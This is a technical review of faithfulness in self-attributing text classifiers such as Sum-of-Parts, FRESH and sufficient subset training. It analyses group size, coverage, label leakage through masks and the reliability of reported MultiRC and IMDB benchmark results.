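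"Not bad" is praise, and BERT interpreted it correctly. The update discourages this group only because the review as a whole is negative. In a positive review, the same update would favour it. Since the selector reads the whole text, it can learn to predict the class and pass BERT mainly the evidence for that class. The loss does not reward it for including evidence against that class.

The derivative is also coarse, because it doesn't measure each word's own effect on the prediction. If raising λ would reduce the loss, the update raises the scores of all the words in the group and lowers those of all other words, by amounts that depend only on how much attention each word already has. The update would be the same if "flat" alone had produced the logit of −2 and "taste" had contributed nothing. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax instead estimates a separate effect for every token. Groups with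 a weight of zero give the selector no direct signal, because their λ is multiplied by zero.

Another problem occurs when attention is spread evenly, as it may be early in training. The top 20 per cent of the tokens then have only 0.2 of the attention, so λ is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the logits enter the loss with the wrong sign. The selector's update still has the correct sign, but the weighting module's is reversed, so the module learns to give more weight to groups that contradict the label. This continues until the groups contain more than half of the attention in their lists.

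λ is probably used only in training, but the paper by You and colleagues is inconsistent about this. Its main description, algorithm and test of fidelity all use the sum of c · y, while its appendix on the loss includes λ in the formula for the "final prediction". The same appendix supports the training-only reading, since it introduces λ as a factor for optimization and calls it a "gradient-passing" scale. The overview of their code, *Sum-of-Parts (SOP) Models* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2024), doesn't settle the question, and its demonstrations cover photographs and cosmology but not text.

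Whether λ is used after training affects what the explanation means. With λ, the example's output is −0.55 instead of −1.25, and the probability of a positive review is 0.37 instead of 0.22. If the two λ values were 0.1 and 0.8, the output would be +0.05 and the predicted class would change, even with the same groups, weights and logits, so an explanation that listed only those three would be incomplete. If λ is not used after training, the explanation is complete, but the model predicts with a formula that training did not optimise.

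### Faithful by construction

You et al. called the workshop version "faithful-by-construction", and they make the same claim for the later one. They argue that the prediction uses exactly the listed groups, each with its listed weight. Without λ, this is correct as arithmetic. In the example, the contributions of −1.5 and +0.25 add up exactly to the output.

The fidelity test measures this property by comparing the model's class probabilities with those computed from the summed contributions. Sum-of-Parts gets a perfect score of 0, while the post-hoc methods score between 1.55 and 2.77 on MultiRC. The model's design guarantees this 0, because Sum-of-Parts already computes its class probabilities from the summed contributions. Any self-attributing network scores 0, including one with a single group that contains the entire text.

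A reader also can't use the exact sum to work out what would happen if the text changed. The weights must add up to 1, so if "not", "bad" is removed and "taste", "flat" takes over the whole weight, the output is −2. Subtracting the phrase's contribution of +0.25 would give −1.5 instead. The phrase therefore made a difference of 0.75 in this case. The selector might also choose other words for the shorter text, which would change the logits too.

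In this example, the weighting module determines the class. If c is the weight of the group "taste", "flat", the output is −2c + (1 − c) = 1 − 3c, which is positive when c is below one third and negative when it is above, so BERT's two logits are compatible with either class. A reader can see that c is 0.75 but not why, because a trained network computes c from the groups' hidden states, which nobody can interpret directly. A full explanation of the prediction would also have to explain the value of c.

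The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the output lies between the lowest and highest group logits. If BERT classifies every group as criticism, no choice of weights can make the review positive. This is a stronger guarantee than a self-attributing network with unrestricted weights offers, since such a network can output anything, as the theory of single-word scores showed. The guarantee is weaker when 20 groups produce a wide range of logits for the module to weight.

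The selector reads the full text, and its choices are also unexplained. The explanation is therefore exact only for the steps after the selection.

Sum-of-Parts also explains the combined model rather than the original classifier. BERT might output −2.5 from the full beer review where Sum-of-Parts outputs −1.25 from the two groups, and the groups don't explain why BERT output −2.5.

### What freezing the backbone prevents

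Because BERT is frozen, it can't learn to treat the selector's choices as a code for the class. If it receives only a full stop, it responds as it would have without the selector, and probably doesn't favour the correct class. Freezing also removes the cause of interlocking, since BERT can't specialise in the phrases that the selector happens to choose early in training. FRESH's final classifier can still learn such a code, because it trains on the selected text.

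The weighting module isn't frozen, however, and it trains together with the selector. Suppose the selector adds a comma to each group that should get a high weight. The module could learn to give high scores to hidden states that reflect a comma. The selector could then control the weights through punctuation, while BERT's logits barely changed. This code would be less powerful than the usual kind, since it could only choose among logits that BERT produces. There is no evidence that Sum-of-Parts learns such a code, but freezing BERT doesn't rule it out.

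A selector can also control BERT's predictions without any code. For example, each review in a collection of mixed reviews might contain the words "good" and "bad" once, in random order. Only the closing words, "would buy again" or "would not buy again", determine the class. A BERT trained on ordinary reviews classifies "good" alone as positive and "bad" alone as negative. The selector reads the closing words, then keeps only "good" in the positive reviews and only "bad" in the negative ones, so BERT classifies every review correctly.

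The explanation looks sensible but is misleading. "Good" occurs in every review, so its presence is no evidence of the class. All the information comes from whether the selector shows it. This is encoding by Puli and colleagues' definition, because the probability of a positive review is 0.5 given the word "good" and 1 given that the selector kept it. The predictor only had to respond to words in the normal way, without adapting to anything.

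### The mask-probing test

You and colleagues recognise that a selector might put the label into the masks, in which case, they argue, a reader would learn little about the prediction from the weights. To check, they train a separate model, called a *probe*, to predict the class from the masks alone. High accuracy would show that the masks contain the label. They report results for ImageNet photographs, where chance accuracy is 0.10 per cent, but none for text. The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of probe in per cent, and its last column gives the highest result among all 13 methods.

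| Probe | Sum-of-Parts | FRESH | Highest of 13 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.10 | 2.55 | 13.40 |
| Linear model | 2.62 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Vision transformer | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

You and colleagues base their conclusion on the first row, where Sum-of-Parts is exactly at chance. They set aside the other two probes because these don't separate the methods. But whether the masks leak doesn't depend on how other methods score. A linear probe identified the class 26 times as often as chance would, so the masks contain some information about it. The first probe's failure doesn't change this, because one probe can miss information that another finds. The methods also don't look alike on the linear probe, since two of them scored only 0.15 per cent.

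An accuracy of 2.62 per cent is still low, and some of it may be harmless, because a mask that follows a bird's outline reveals something about the class just by marking the right object. The result therefore gives no strong reason to suspect a code in the image model, but it doesn't show that the masks leak nothing.

The test would be less informative for text, even if someone ran it. A mask records positions, so a probe can detect a selector that keeps early tokens in one class and late tokens in the other. But it can't detect the selector in the mixed reviews above, because "good" and "bad" appear there in random order. The positions of the kept words are therefore unrelated to the class, and no probe would do better than chance. To detect this kind of steering, a test has to use both the selected words and the fact that they were selected, as STRIPE-X does.

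### Partial inputs and a model trained on whole texts

BERT learned to classify whole passages, and because the backbone is frozen, it cannot adapt to the fragments that Sum-of-Parts gives it, which have 80 per cent of the tokens missing. These fragments are *out of distribution*, meaning that they differ from anything in the training data. A network's output on such inputs can be arbitrary.

You and colleagues acknowledge the risk but consider it small for modern transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. They attribute this robustness to the altered examples used in pretraining, and they cite a study in which a vision transformer mostly kept its original prediction when parts of an image were blacked out, while an older type of image network kept its prediction less often. This evidence concerns photographs, where neighbouring patches often show parts of the same object. In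 text, deleting "not" from "not bad" reverses the meaning, and no remaining word restores it. BERT's pretraining did include hidden words, but only about 15 per cent of the tokens.

HardKuma did poorly on MultiRC, and Jain and colleagues suspected that keeping most of BERT's layers fixed was the cause. That gives some reason for concern about Sum-of-Parts, which keeps all of the backbone's layers fixed.

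The notation g ⊙ x also does not specify what BERT receives in place of a missing token. It could be an empty word vector, a padding symbol or a shorter text with the gaps closed, and BERT's output may differ for each. On MultiRC, if the 20 per cent cut applies to every token, including those of the question and the candidate answer, a group can omit the answer that BERT has to classify.

Partial inputs affect the explanation as well as the accuracy. Suppose frozen BERT outputs −0.5 from an empty text. Its logits of −2 and +1 then consist of this default and the effect of the words, which is −1.5 for "taste", "flat" and +1.5 for "not", "bad". The output is

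−0.5 + 0.75 · (−1.5) + 0.25 · 1.5 = −1.25

The two groups move BERT by the same amount in opposite directions, but the criticism appears twice as strong as the praise when judged by their logits. This is because Sum-of-Parts attributes BERT's default output, the one it gives for an empty text, to the words. Subtracting that output would correct the problem in this example, but it would not do so in cases where BERT's reaction to missing words depends on which words are missing.

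Training can make matters worse because it rewards the selector for choosing fragments that lead BERT to the correct class, whether BERT relies on the words' meaning or on a quirk in how it handles broken text. With enough training, the selector could learn to exploit such quirks. The groups would then accurately show which words produced the logits but contain nothing a person would accept as evidence.

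Training the predictor on the selector's fragments would prepare it for such inputs, but it could also learn the selector's code. EVAL-X avoids both problems by training its predictor on random masks. The same approach could work here if BERT were trained on randomly masked passages, including many that keep only 20 per cent of the tokens, and then frozen before training the selector. BERT would then have had some training on fragments but could not adapt to the selector. However, it would no longer be the original classifier, and the selector could still steer its prediction by selecting only one side of a mixed review.

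## How group size and number affect faithfulness

In Sum-of-Parts, each group holds 20 per cent of the tokens and a text has at most 20 groups. A reader cannot tell from either figure how much of the text the prediction depends on. Papers on groups rarely discuss this quantity, called coverage.

### Size, number and coverage

Here are three ways to group words in the beer review "The smell is not bad , but the taste is flat .", assuming every group has a non-zero weight.

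| Groups | Size of each group | Number of groups | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| {not, bad, taste, flat} | 33% | 1 | 33% |
| {not, bad}, {taste, flat} | 17% | 2 | 33% |
| {taste, flat}, {is, flat} | 17% | 2 | 25% |

The first two rows highlight the same four words, but only the second puts the praise and the criticism in separate groups. The third row has the same number and size of groups as the second, but it includes fewer different words from the review because its groups share a word.

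The design guarantees that a token outside every group with non-zero weight has no effect on the group predictions that enter the sum. This guarantee applies to fewer tokens as these groups cover more of the input. If they cover 99 per cent of a 300-token passage, it applies to about three tokens.

Coverage rises quickly with the number of groups. Suppose each group is an independent random 20 per cent of the tokens. A token is missing from any given group with probability 0.8 and from all m groups with probability 0.8^m, so the expected coverage is 1 − 0.8^m.

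| Groups | Expected coverage | Total length of the groups, for a 300-token text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60 tokens |
| 2 | 36% | 120 tokens |
| 5 | 67% | 300 tokens |
| 10 | 89% | 600 tokens |
| 20 | 99% | 1,200 tokens |

Anyone who read all 20 groups would read four times as many words as the passage contains.

Coverage depends on how much the groups overlap, and real groups don't overlap at random. Two groups of equal size s with an intersection over union (IOU) have a coverage of 2s / (1 + IOU). Two random groups of 20 per cent have an IOU of about 0.11, which gives the 36 per cent in the table. If their IOU were 0.5, they would cover only 27 per cent. ConRAT's overlap penalty pushes coverage towards the sum of the group sizes. Sum-of-Parts has no such penalty and tends to produce similar groups for text, so its coverage is probably well below the random figure.

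No paper on the group methods described so far appears to report coverage for text. For MultiRC, You and colleagues give neither the coverage nor the number of groups with non-zero weight, so coverage could be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent. Their results on maps of matter in the universe suggest that the number of such groups can be very small, since a single group often supplied the whole prediction.

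Comparing FRESH with Sum-of-Parts is complicated even when each selection covers 20 per cent of the text. FRESH makes only one selection, so it predicts from a fifth of the text. Sum-of-Parts can select a different fifth for each group, so its prediction may draw on nearly all of the text.

### More words can make a selection less sufficient

The whole text is perfectly sufficient for its own prediction but explains nothing. A single token is easy to read but can't express "not bad". One can't simply add words until the score is good enough, because sufficiency doesn't improve steadily between these extremes, as this table of invented probabilities shows.

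| Kept tokens | Probability of "negative" | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "not", "bad" | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| "taste", "flat" | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "not", "taste", "flat" | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| "not", "bad", "taste", "flat" | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| all 12 | 0.90 | 0 |

Adding "not" to "taste", "flat" makes the selection look like a denial that the taste is flat, and adding "bad" as well undoes this. The first row is more worrying because "bad" alone preserves the negative prediction quite well, although it is part of a compliment in the review. A method that looks for the shortest sufficient selection could therefore choose only "bad".

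Repeated evidence causes a different problem. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The taste is flat , dull and stale ." a 0.95 probability of being negative, and any one of the three adjectives alone gives 0.85. Keeping only "flat" then gives a sufficiency of 0.10, which is good. But removing "flat" lowers the probability only to 0.93, so its comprehensiveness is 0.02, which is poor. Both scores are accurate, because "flat" is enough for the prediction but not necessary for it.

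*What made you do this?* deals with this by looking for a collection of separate subsets, called *sufficient input subsets* (SIS). *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022), which applies the method to models of program code, lists the conditions. The subsets share no features, and for a threshold τ:

1. Each subset alone gives the class a probability of at least τ.
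2. No smaller part of any subset does so.
3. With all the subsets removed, the rest of the input gives a probability below τ.

With τ at 0.8, the three adjectives form three one-word subsets. Each subset has to be sufficient, but only the whole collection has to be comprehensive. The text and the classifier then determine the number of subsets, which indicates how often the evidence repeats. These subsets are alternatives, whereas the groups in Sum-of-Parts are terms in a sum. If the classifier treats "bad" alone as criticism, {bad} can still meet the first two conditions in the original beer review.

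### Changing the size and number in Sum-of-Parts

You et al. trained Sum-of-Parts with groups of 20 per cent, then tested it at other sizes without retraining by taking more or fewer tokens from the top of the same attention lists. On photographs, its error grew more slowly than that of other self-attributing networks as the groups shrank below 20 per cent. On MultiRC, Sum-of-Parts was best at 20 per cent, but FRESH was slightly better at the sizes Sum-of-Parts had not trained on. They suggest this is because FRESH was designed for language.

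They conclude that a model trained at one group size also works well at others. The results on photographs support this better than the results on text. For most group sizes on MultiRC, a method with one group matched or beat a method with up to 20 groups, even though the 20 groups could draw on far more of the passage. The advantage of several groups on this task seems to depend on using the group size chosen for training.

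You et al. tested the number of groups only on photographs. They compared 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 groups and found that performance improved up to 5 groups and then levelled off. The error rate was 6 percentage points higher with 2 groups than with 5. They point out that using 5 groups instead of 20 would cut computation to about a quarter.

Going from 2 random groups to 5 raises the expected coverage of the picture from 36 to 67 per cent, so the improvement could come from having more groups or from covering more of the picture. Two random groups of 43 per cent would also cover about 67 per cent. If they did as well as five groups of 20 per cent, coverage would be the likelier cause. You et al. don't report such a comparison.

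Having several groups also affects the usual tests of faithfulness. For these tests, You and colleagues grow or shrink all the groups together in steps of 10 per cent and record the model's highest class probability as a fraction of its value on the full input. On MultiRC, Sum-of-Parts had the best insertion score of 12 methods (1.018, where higher is better) and the worst deletion score (0.949, where lower is better). FRESH scored 0.937 on insertion and 0.710 on deletion.

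They argue that the deletion test is biased towards models that rely on few features. If a picture contains several flowers and a model relies on only one, removing that flower drastically changes the prediction. Removing one flower has little effect on a model that averages over all of them, though its explanation may be just as faithful. This is another case of the repeated evidence problem, and the argument is sound in principle.

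The MultiRC scores could have a simpler cause. With two classes, the highest class probability can't fall below 0.5, so if a model starts at 0.55, the recorded fraction can't fall below 0.91. The deletion test also counts a wrong prediction as 1. Sum-of-Parts scores close to 1 on both tests, as expected if its confidence is low throughout and hardly depends on how much text the groups contain. The scores alone can't show whether its groups compensate for one another.

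### How much text a classifier and a reader need

With one rationale, size and coverage are the same, so the effect of length is easier to isolate. This effect varies a great deal with the task and the network. In the experiments with a teacher, a BERT classifier lost almost no performance on film reviews when the rationale kept a tenth of the text. In the same work, Dai and Goebel varied the target from 5 to 75 per cent of the image patches on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell as the rationale shrank, and fell faster for smaller networks. Harder tasks also need larger rationales. At 15 per cent of the patches, the accuracy of their largest vision network dropped from 0.984 to 0.964 on CIFAR-10, but from 0.947 to 0.830 on CIFAR-100, where they used 20 classes instead of 10.

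*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces LimitedInk, a model that extracts rationales of a chosen length. To select k of n tokens, it makes k Gumbel-softmax draws, as L2X does. It then sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and penalizes their distance from a list of n − k zeros followed by k ones. For 12 tokens and k = 2, a mask with values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and nine zeros has a penalty of 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.8. The penalty is 0 only when two values are 1 and the rest are 0.

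A separate LimitedInk model was trained for each rationale length from 10 to 50 per cent of the text, on five collections from the ERASER benchmark. Classification scores were best at 50 per cent on three collections, including MultiRC, at 40 per cent on another and at 30 per cent on the last. At its best length, LimitedInk matched or beat the full-text classifier on four collections and was one point behind on film reviews (weighted F1 of 0.90 against 0.91). Shorter rationales can still do well on MultiRC, where FRESH came within a point of the full-text score using 20 per cent of the text.

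For the main experiment, Shen and colleagues took 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly and extracted a rationale of each length from each review. For comparison, they selected random words that matched the rationales in total length and average number of separate pieces. Crowd workers saw only the selected words, with gaps of random length in between, and guessed whether the review was positive or negative. The researchers split the workers into ten groups so that nobody would see the same review twice and could gradually piece it together. In all, 110 people completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each.

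When people saw 10 per cent of the text, they were right 61 per cent of the time with the model's words and 63 per cent of the time with random ones. Longer rationales had higher F1 scores.

| Share of text shown | Negative reviews: LimitedInk | Negative reviews: random | Positive reviews: LimitedInk | Positive reviews: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
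| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Choosing the words helped most at 40 per cent, which is about where Shen and colleagues think people's accuracy begins to level off. Earlier work on the same reviews mostly used 10 to 30 per cent.

The result at 10 per cent supports the claim that very short rationales were no better than random words, but not that they were worse. With about 585 judgments per condition, the standard error of the difference would be nearly three points even if all the judgments were independent, which is more than the two-point gap. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference between the two methods, but their test compares the average label people chose, not how often they were right.

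Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that their study covers only one collection and one model's rationales, and that it measures whether people can guess the label, not whether the rationale is faithful. In their introduction's example, the rationale works for the model but misleads the person. With a fifth of the text, the model correctly predicted a positive review from the word "life-affirming", which did not express the writer's opinion in context.

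It isn't clear how these findings about rationale length apply to groups. A group containing 20 per cent of the text is in the range where people gained little from the model's choice of words, but Sum-of-Parts shows the reader several groups and their weights. Several short groups might together give as much context as one rationale containing 40 per cent of the text. They might also confuse the reader by repeating the same words with different gaps.

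### Training a network to give a short sufficient subset

Longer rationales may help readers, but much of the theoretical work looks for the smallest subset that settles the prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three versions of "sufficient", which differ in what happens to the other features:

- *Baseline* sufficiency replaces them with fixed values. For text, this is the special token that marks a hidden word in BERT's pretraining.
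- *Probabilistic* sufficiency replaces them at random, and the predicted class must stay the same with high probability.
- *Robust* sufficiency requires the class to stay the same for every replacement within a given range.

In the beer review, "bad" may be sufficient when every other word is hidden. It is less likely to be sufficient when the other words are replaced at random, because some replacements will change its meaning. If the prediction had to stay the same for every possible replacement, even the group "taste", "flat" would fail, because the word between them could be "never". Only this strictest test guarantees that adding words to a group never makes it insufficient, because fixing more words leaves fewer possible replacements.

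Finding the smallest subset is difficult in all three versions. A 300-token text has about 10⁹⁰ subsets, and Bassan and colleagues prove that if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no fast algorithm works in every case. For networks with ReLU activations, which are common, the baseline problem is NP-complete, and the other two are believed to be harder still.

They also state that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest baseline subset, where n is the number of features and ε is any positive number. Their proof fails because it equates the subset with the points left in a graph after removing its largest clique, a set of points that are all connected to one another. A simple algorithm can always find a clique whose removal leaves at most twice as many points as removing the largest one.

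The claim is still true, and a construction they use elsewhere in the paper is enough to prove it:

1. Take a logical formula with m variables and add unused variables until there are n.
2. Build a network that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if all n variables are 1. Explain its output for the input of all ones, with zero as the replacement value.
3. If some assignment makes the formula true, the variables that are 1 in it form a sufficient subset of at most m features. Otherwise, only the full set of n is sufficient.
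4. An algorithm that always got within a factor smaller than n/m would therefore reveal whether the formula can be true, which is the standard NP-complete problem. With enough unused variables, n/m exceeds n^(1−ε).

These are worst cases, so they don't show that short subsets are hard to find in ordinary reviews.

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to output a subset along with its prediction. Their method, *sufficient subset training* (SST), works in two passes. In the first, the network processes the full text and outputs the class and a score between 0 and 1 for each token. The subset S consists of the tokens that score at least 0.5. In the second, the network processes the text again with everything outside S replaced. The loss is

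L = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card

L_pred is the usual prediction loss for the full text. L_faith is the cross-entropy between the second prediction and the class predicted in the first pass, so it is low when the subset preserves the first prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. L_card is the sum of the token scores. Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and tune ξ, which controls the size of the subset.

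The table gives results for BERT on IMDB film reviews and on SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate. Sizes are percentages of the text. The other columns give the percentage of predictions that stayed the same when the researchers hid the remaining tokens or replaced them at random. SIS and Anchors, a post-hoc method that searches for words that nearly guarantee the prediction, explain an ordinary classifier.

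| Method | IMDB: size | IMDB: hidden | IMDB: random | SNLI: size | SNLI: hidden | SNLI: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, trained with hidden tokens | 29.0 | 98.1 | 75.7 | 39.0 | 95.9 | 44.8 |
| SST, trained with random tokens | 49.7 | 77.7 | 95.7 | 53.7 | 93.1 | 95.4 |
| SIS | 22.6 | 97.9 | 89.0 | 12.7 | 49.3 | 44.8 |
| Anchors | 1.1 | 39.6 | 89.1 | 10.0 | 40.2 | 35.2 |

SST reduced classification accuracy by less than one point on both tasks. It produces an explanation in about a millisecond, while on IMDB, SIS took 15 seconds per review and Anchors took 22 seconds and ran out of time on a fifth of the reviews. SST clearly improved sufficiency on SNLI. On IMDB with hidden tokens, SIS did nearly as well with a smaller subset, so SST's advantage there is speed.

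A subset of words that is sufficient under one replacement method is often insufficient under another. On SNLI, subsets trained with hidden tokens preserved the prediction 95.9 per cent of the time when tested the same way, but 44.8 per cent of the time with random replacements. A statement such as "29 per cent of the review is enough" therefore means little unless the reader knows the replacement method.

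Training may not have determined the size of the larger subsets. Bassan and colleagues say these subsets are larger because random replacement is a harder condition to meet. But in their experiments on handwritten digits, the size settled at 50 per cent as ξ approached zero. They explain that the scores start random, so about half exceed the threshold of 0.5, and a tiny ξ hardly moves them. The text models with random replacement used a ξ of 10⁻⁷, and their subsets hold 49.7 and 53.7 per cent of the tokens. At that value, a 300-token text in which every token scores 1 adds only 0.00003 to the loss. Testing random subsets of the same size would show whether the choice of tokens matters.

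Very small subsets are also suspicious because the choice of subset can itself encode the prediction. On the digits, SST with random replacement kept 0.65 per cent of the pixels, about 5 out of 784, and preserved the prediction 99.1 per cent of the time. L2X achieved something similar with one pixel by encoding the digit in its choice of pixel. SST could learn such a code too, because training adapts the network to the subsets it selects. The official prediction comes from the first pass over the full input, so accuracy on full inputs wouldn't reveal the code, and words outside the subset may have influenced the prediction. An independent predictor such as EVAL-X would be a better check for such a code.

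### Ways to choose the size

Selecting a fixed share of each text's words, as FRESH and Sum-of-Parts do, is simple and makes methods easy to compare. But it assumes that evidence takes up the same proportion of every text, and a decisive phrase may be as short in a long MultiRC passage as in a beer review. Sum-of-Parts also makes all groups in a text the same size, so in a long passage, a group containing a two-word interaction must also include dozens of other words.

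With a penalty on length, the size can vary from text to text. The designer instead chooses how heavily to weigh each extra word against prediction error, and assumes that the same weighting suits every text. The resulting size is hard to predict, as the tiny values of ξ in SST show.

A constraint states the desired size directly. In one version, which Shen and colleagues use as a baseline, the penalty is zero up to a limit and rises above it, so the designer needs to know only the maximum acceptable length. Dai and Goebel's squared penalty also applies to rationales shorter than the target. For a 256-token review with a target of 10 per cent, a 20-token rationale has no penalty under the first rule but one of (20 − 25.6)² = 31.4, before weighting, under the second. The second rule therefore pushes the selector to add words even if 20 were enough.

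Choosing a group size for each input avoids using the same size for all of them, but requires a test for when to stop adding words. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) starts from post-hoc token scores and a maximum length N. For every k up to N, it masks the k highest-scoring tokens and measures how much the model's output changes, then keeps the k with the largest change. Suppose the scores in the beer review rank "flat" first, then "taste", "bad" and "not".

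| Tokens masked | Probability of "negative" | Change from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| "flat" | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| "flat", "taste" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "flat", "taste", "bad" | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| all four | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The method keeps two tokens, a sensible length for the criticism. It leaves out the praise, "not bad", because masking it reduces the total change. The rule thus assumes that a good explanation contains only evidence for the prediction. It also selects for nearly the same quantity that comprehensiveness measures, so a good comprehensiveness score is weak evidence that it chose well.

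A minimum-size rule such as SIS or SST treats the shortest sufficient subset as the best explanation. In the beer review, that subset could be the single word "bad". Requiring the prediction to hold under random replacements makes this less likely but makes the subset longer.

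## Group methods and single-rationale methods on the same data

Several groups of words can give a predictor more of the text than a single rationale does, and they can separate praise from criticism. Testing whether this improves the prediction or the explanation requires running both kinds of method on the same texts. You et al. (2025) compared Sum-of-Parts with FRESH and ten post-hoc methods on MultiRC. Antognini and Faltings (2021) compared ConRAT with several jointly trained selectors and predictors on beer and Amazon reviews. Both tests used older networks (BERT and small recurrent networks), so the rankings may not hold for current language models.

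### Sum-of-Parts and FRESH on MultiRC

All the methods in the MultiRC test share one backbone, a frozen BERT trained on whole passages. You and colleagues turned each post-hoc method into a classifier by running this BERT on only the 20 per cent of tokens that the method scored highest. RISE, for example, scores a token by BERT's average output over random masks that keep it. Archipelago searches for sets of tokens that interact. The error rate in the table is the share of answers the model misclassified, and overlap is the plain IOU with the human markings.

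| Method | Groups | Error rate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full text | – | 0.318 ± 0.021 | – |
| Sum-of-Parts | up to 20 | 0.366 ± 0.021 | 0.176 ± 0.008 |
| RISE, top 20% | 1 | 0.366 ± 0.025 | 0.150 ± 0.018 |
| FRESH, not retrained | 1 | 0.386 ± 0.039 | 0.176 ± 0.016 |
| LIME, top 20% | 1 | 0.475 ± 0.031 | 0.177 ± 0.012 |
| Archipelago, top groups | varies | 0.515 ± 0.011 | 0.098 ± 0.002 |

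Sum-of-Parts and RISE tie for the lowest error rate among the methods that select tokens, but RISE uses a single selection and no training. The error rate of Sum-of-Parts is 0.020 lower than that of FRESH, a gap about half the uncertainty on FRESH's figure. On ImageNet photographs the gap is far wider, with error rates of 0.267 for Sum-of-Parts and 0.537 for FRESH.

The researchers also seem to have tested on only 101 examples. The error rates of all twelve methods that select tokens equal, to three decimal places, a whole number divided by 101, which would be very unlikely otherwise. The benchmark's test set has 4,848 examples, exactly 48 times 101, so they may have taken every 48th one.

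If so, Sum-of-Parts made 37 mistakes and FRESH made 39. Even if the two methods disagreed on only two examples, chance would produce such a one-sided result half the time. The sampling error of a single error rate would be nearly five percentage points, more than any uncertainty in the table. Unless the methods tend to fail on the same examples, a gap must be about 14 mistakes to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Only Archipelago, with 52 mistakes, is that far behind Sum-of-Parts. The full-text figure of 0.318 doesn't fit the pattern and may come from a different sample, so the loss of about five points from using groups is also uncertain.

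The version of FRESH in this table also omits the step that defines Jain et al.'s method, which is training a new classifier on the selected text. You et al. wanted to leave the backbone unchanged, so they passed the tokens with the most attention to the existing classifier. They describe this for their image network, but their reason applies equally to BERT.

Omitting the retraining could easily determine which method scores better. In the original experiments, FRESH scored 0.67 on MultiRC with 20 per cent of the text, and the full-text model scored 0.68. In the 2025 test, full-text accuracy is also 0.68, but FRESH without retraining scores 0.61. If retraining brought FRESH within one point of the full-text model, its error rate would be about 0.33, lower than that of Sum-of-Parts. This projection is rough because the older scores are macro F1 and come from the best of four variants.

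Freezing the classifier keeps it from learning a code, but the test then compares Sum-of-Parts with attention-based selection, so the baseline should not be called FRESH. You et al. also suggest that earlier self-attributing networks lost accuracy partly because some, such as FRESH, use too few groups. Their MultiRC result can't support this, because the baseline's lack of retraining may explain its lower accuracy. They didn't test a jointly trained selector and predictor, such as the method of Lei et al., which scored 0.64 in the FRESH experiments, about the same as the 0.634 accuracy of Sum-of-Parts.

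The overlap scores are low for every method. The markings cover about 17.4 per cent of the text, so a random 20 per cent of the tokens would have an IOU of about 0.10 with them. Sum-of-Parts, FRESH and LIME score clearly above this level, but Archipelago does not. LIME has the highest overlap, yet its error rate is close to that of a coin flip, so agreement with the markings evidently did little to help BERT answer.

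IOU also suits a single selection better than groups. Suppose the marked evidence is two sentences of 26 tokens each, and a model selects two non-overlapping groups of 60 tokens that contain one sentence each. Each group has an IOU of 26/86, or 0.30, while the two merged into one selection would have 52/120, or 0.43. Scoring the groups one at a time therefore penalizes a model for separating the evidence, which groups are meant to do.

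### Fidelity, insertion and deletion

*Fidelity* compares the model's class probabilities p with the probabilities q that follow from adding up the scores in the explanation:

fidelity = average over texts of Σₖ pₖ · ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The sum runs over the classes, and lower is better. If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 and the summed scores imply 0.60, the score is 0.23. For Sum-of-Parts, p and q are equal by design, so the score is always zero.

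A worthless explanation can also easily get a zero. If BERT's logit for the beer review is −2, an explanation that gives −2 to the comma and 0 to every other token has perfect fidelity. Even exact SHAP scores, which are a sound explanation, usually fail this test because they are defined to add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline, rather than to the output itself.

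The post-hoc fidelity scores for MultiRC may be wrong. For six of the ten methods, You and colleagues print the same score and uncertainty, to three decimals, as for their maps of matter in the universe. Two such different tasks are very unlikely to give identical results, so someone probably copied figures from one column to the other.

The insertion and deletion scores measure the model's highest class probability, relative to the full input, as all groups grow or shrink. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

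| Method | MultiRC: insertion | MultiRC: deletion | Photographs: insertion | Photographs: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-Parts | 1.018 | 0.949 | 0.930 | 0.109 |
| FRESH, not retrained | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.759 | 0.417 |
| LIME, top 20% | 0.869 | 0.778 | 0.859 | 0.476 |
| Archipelago, top groups | 0.669 | 0.920 | 0.719 | 0.548 |

Sum-of-Parts has the best insertion score on MultiRC, but the score doesn't depend on which class has the highest probability. For example, a model could give "true" a probability of 0.6 when it sees the full text, and "false" a probability of 0.6 when it sees any smaller selection. Its prediction would reverse, but its insertion score would be 1, better than FRESH's. A score above 1 means only that the model was on average more confident with part of the text than with all of it.

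Sum-of-Parts has the worst deletion score on MultiRC (lower is better). Two results count against the argument by You and colleagues that this is mainly because its groups compensate for one another. First, methods with one selection should then do well, but the eleven other methods score between 0.710 and 0.920 on MultiRC, with a median of 0.852, although each uses about the same share of the text. Sum-of-Parts is only slightly worse than Archipelago. Second, Sum-of-Parts should also score poorly on photographs, where it can again use up to 20 groups, but it has the best deletion score there.

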